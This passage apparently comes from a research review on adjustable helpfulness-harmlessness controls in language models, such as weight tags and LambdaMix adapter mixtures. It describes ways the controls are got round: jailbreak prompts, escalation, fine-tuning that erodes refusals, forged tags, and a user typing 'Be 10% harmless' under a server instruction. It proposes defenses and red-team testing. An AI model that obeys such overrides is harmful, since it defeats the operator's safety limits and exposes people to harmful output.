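The balance is only a tendency in the model's behaviour, and the prompt can shift it. In the formula, a specialist for harmlessness starts with a high probability that a careful reply is due, but updates that probability as it processes the text. Castillo and colleagues list several ways this fails in models with ordinary safety training, including adversarial prompts, gradual escalation over a conversation and very long contexts. Later fine-tuning can also undo the balance unintentionally. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, a normally pretrained model refused nearly all harmful requests after safety training,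 but complied with over a third of them after a little fine-tuning on school mathematics.

Adapter mixtures such as LambdaMix are an intermediate case. They have a setting, but it is a pair of numbers that the server applies to the parameters, so no text in the prompt can change it. This may be why LambdaMix kept its range in the maths tests, where a fixed instruction in the prompt competed with the weight tag. As with a specialist, a hostile prompt may still shift the behaviour of the loaded mixture.

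### Who may change the setting

People can also misuse a control that works. Across LambdaMix's settings on Qwen3.5-9B, the mean harmlessness score varied by almost two points, and anyone allowed to choose the weight could choose the most harmful setting. With score tags, the lowest harmlessness setting made Guo and colleagues' model easier to jailbreak than a model fine-tuned without tags.

One option is to let users adjust the balance within limits. The limits should be based on measured scores, because a small change in a weight can have a large effect. Among the four responses from the first section, A scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and B scores 7 and 6. If users must put at least 35% of the weight on harmlessness, the best response is never A, and harmlessness never falls below 6. Lowering that minimum by five percentage points, to 30%, lets users choose weights that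 make A the best response, which reduces the harmlessness score to 2.

The developer can also build the limit into training by never drawing weights below the minimum. The model is then never trained on the balances the operator wants to rule out. It may still extrapolate to one if somebody requests it, so the server should reject such requests as well.

Alternatively, the operator can fix the weight on harmlessness and let users set the other weights. For example, harmlessness could get half the weight, and users could divide the other half between helpfulness and brevity. This suits a service whose users disagree far more about style than about safety. The model's harmlessness can still vary, because a shift towards brevity may change how often it refuses or how much detail it gives, so the operator has to measure harmlessness across the weightings users can choose.

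Reserving a setting is harder when it consists of ordinary words. The server can add "Be 80% harmless" to every prompt, but a user can type "Be 10% harmless" underneath, and the model may follow either. Special tokens are easier to protect, since the server can refuse to accept them from users and can stop the model from writing them, as in the toxicity experiment. A user can still ask for the same behavior in ordinary words. Castillo and colleagues cite earlier work that trains models to give some instructions priority over others, or to process instructions and data differently. These methods could also protect a weight tag, though none of the studies of weight tags discussed here has tried them.

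With adapter mixtures and separate channels, the operator can keep the setting on the server, hidden from users. But if the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone who runs the model can choose any setting. For a public release, a specialist model or one trained on a narrow range of objective weights is the more cautious choice, although anyone who downloads it can still fine-tune it.

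Whatever the arrangement, the operator should test the least harmless setting a user can reach, using prompts that contain forged tags and text that argues against the setting. Testing on ordinary prompts measures only how well the control works when nothing in the prompt opposes it.
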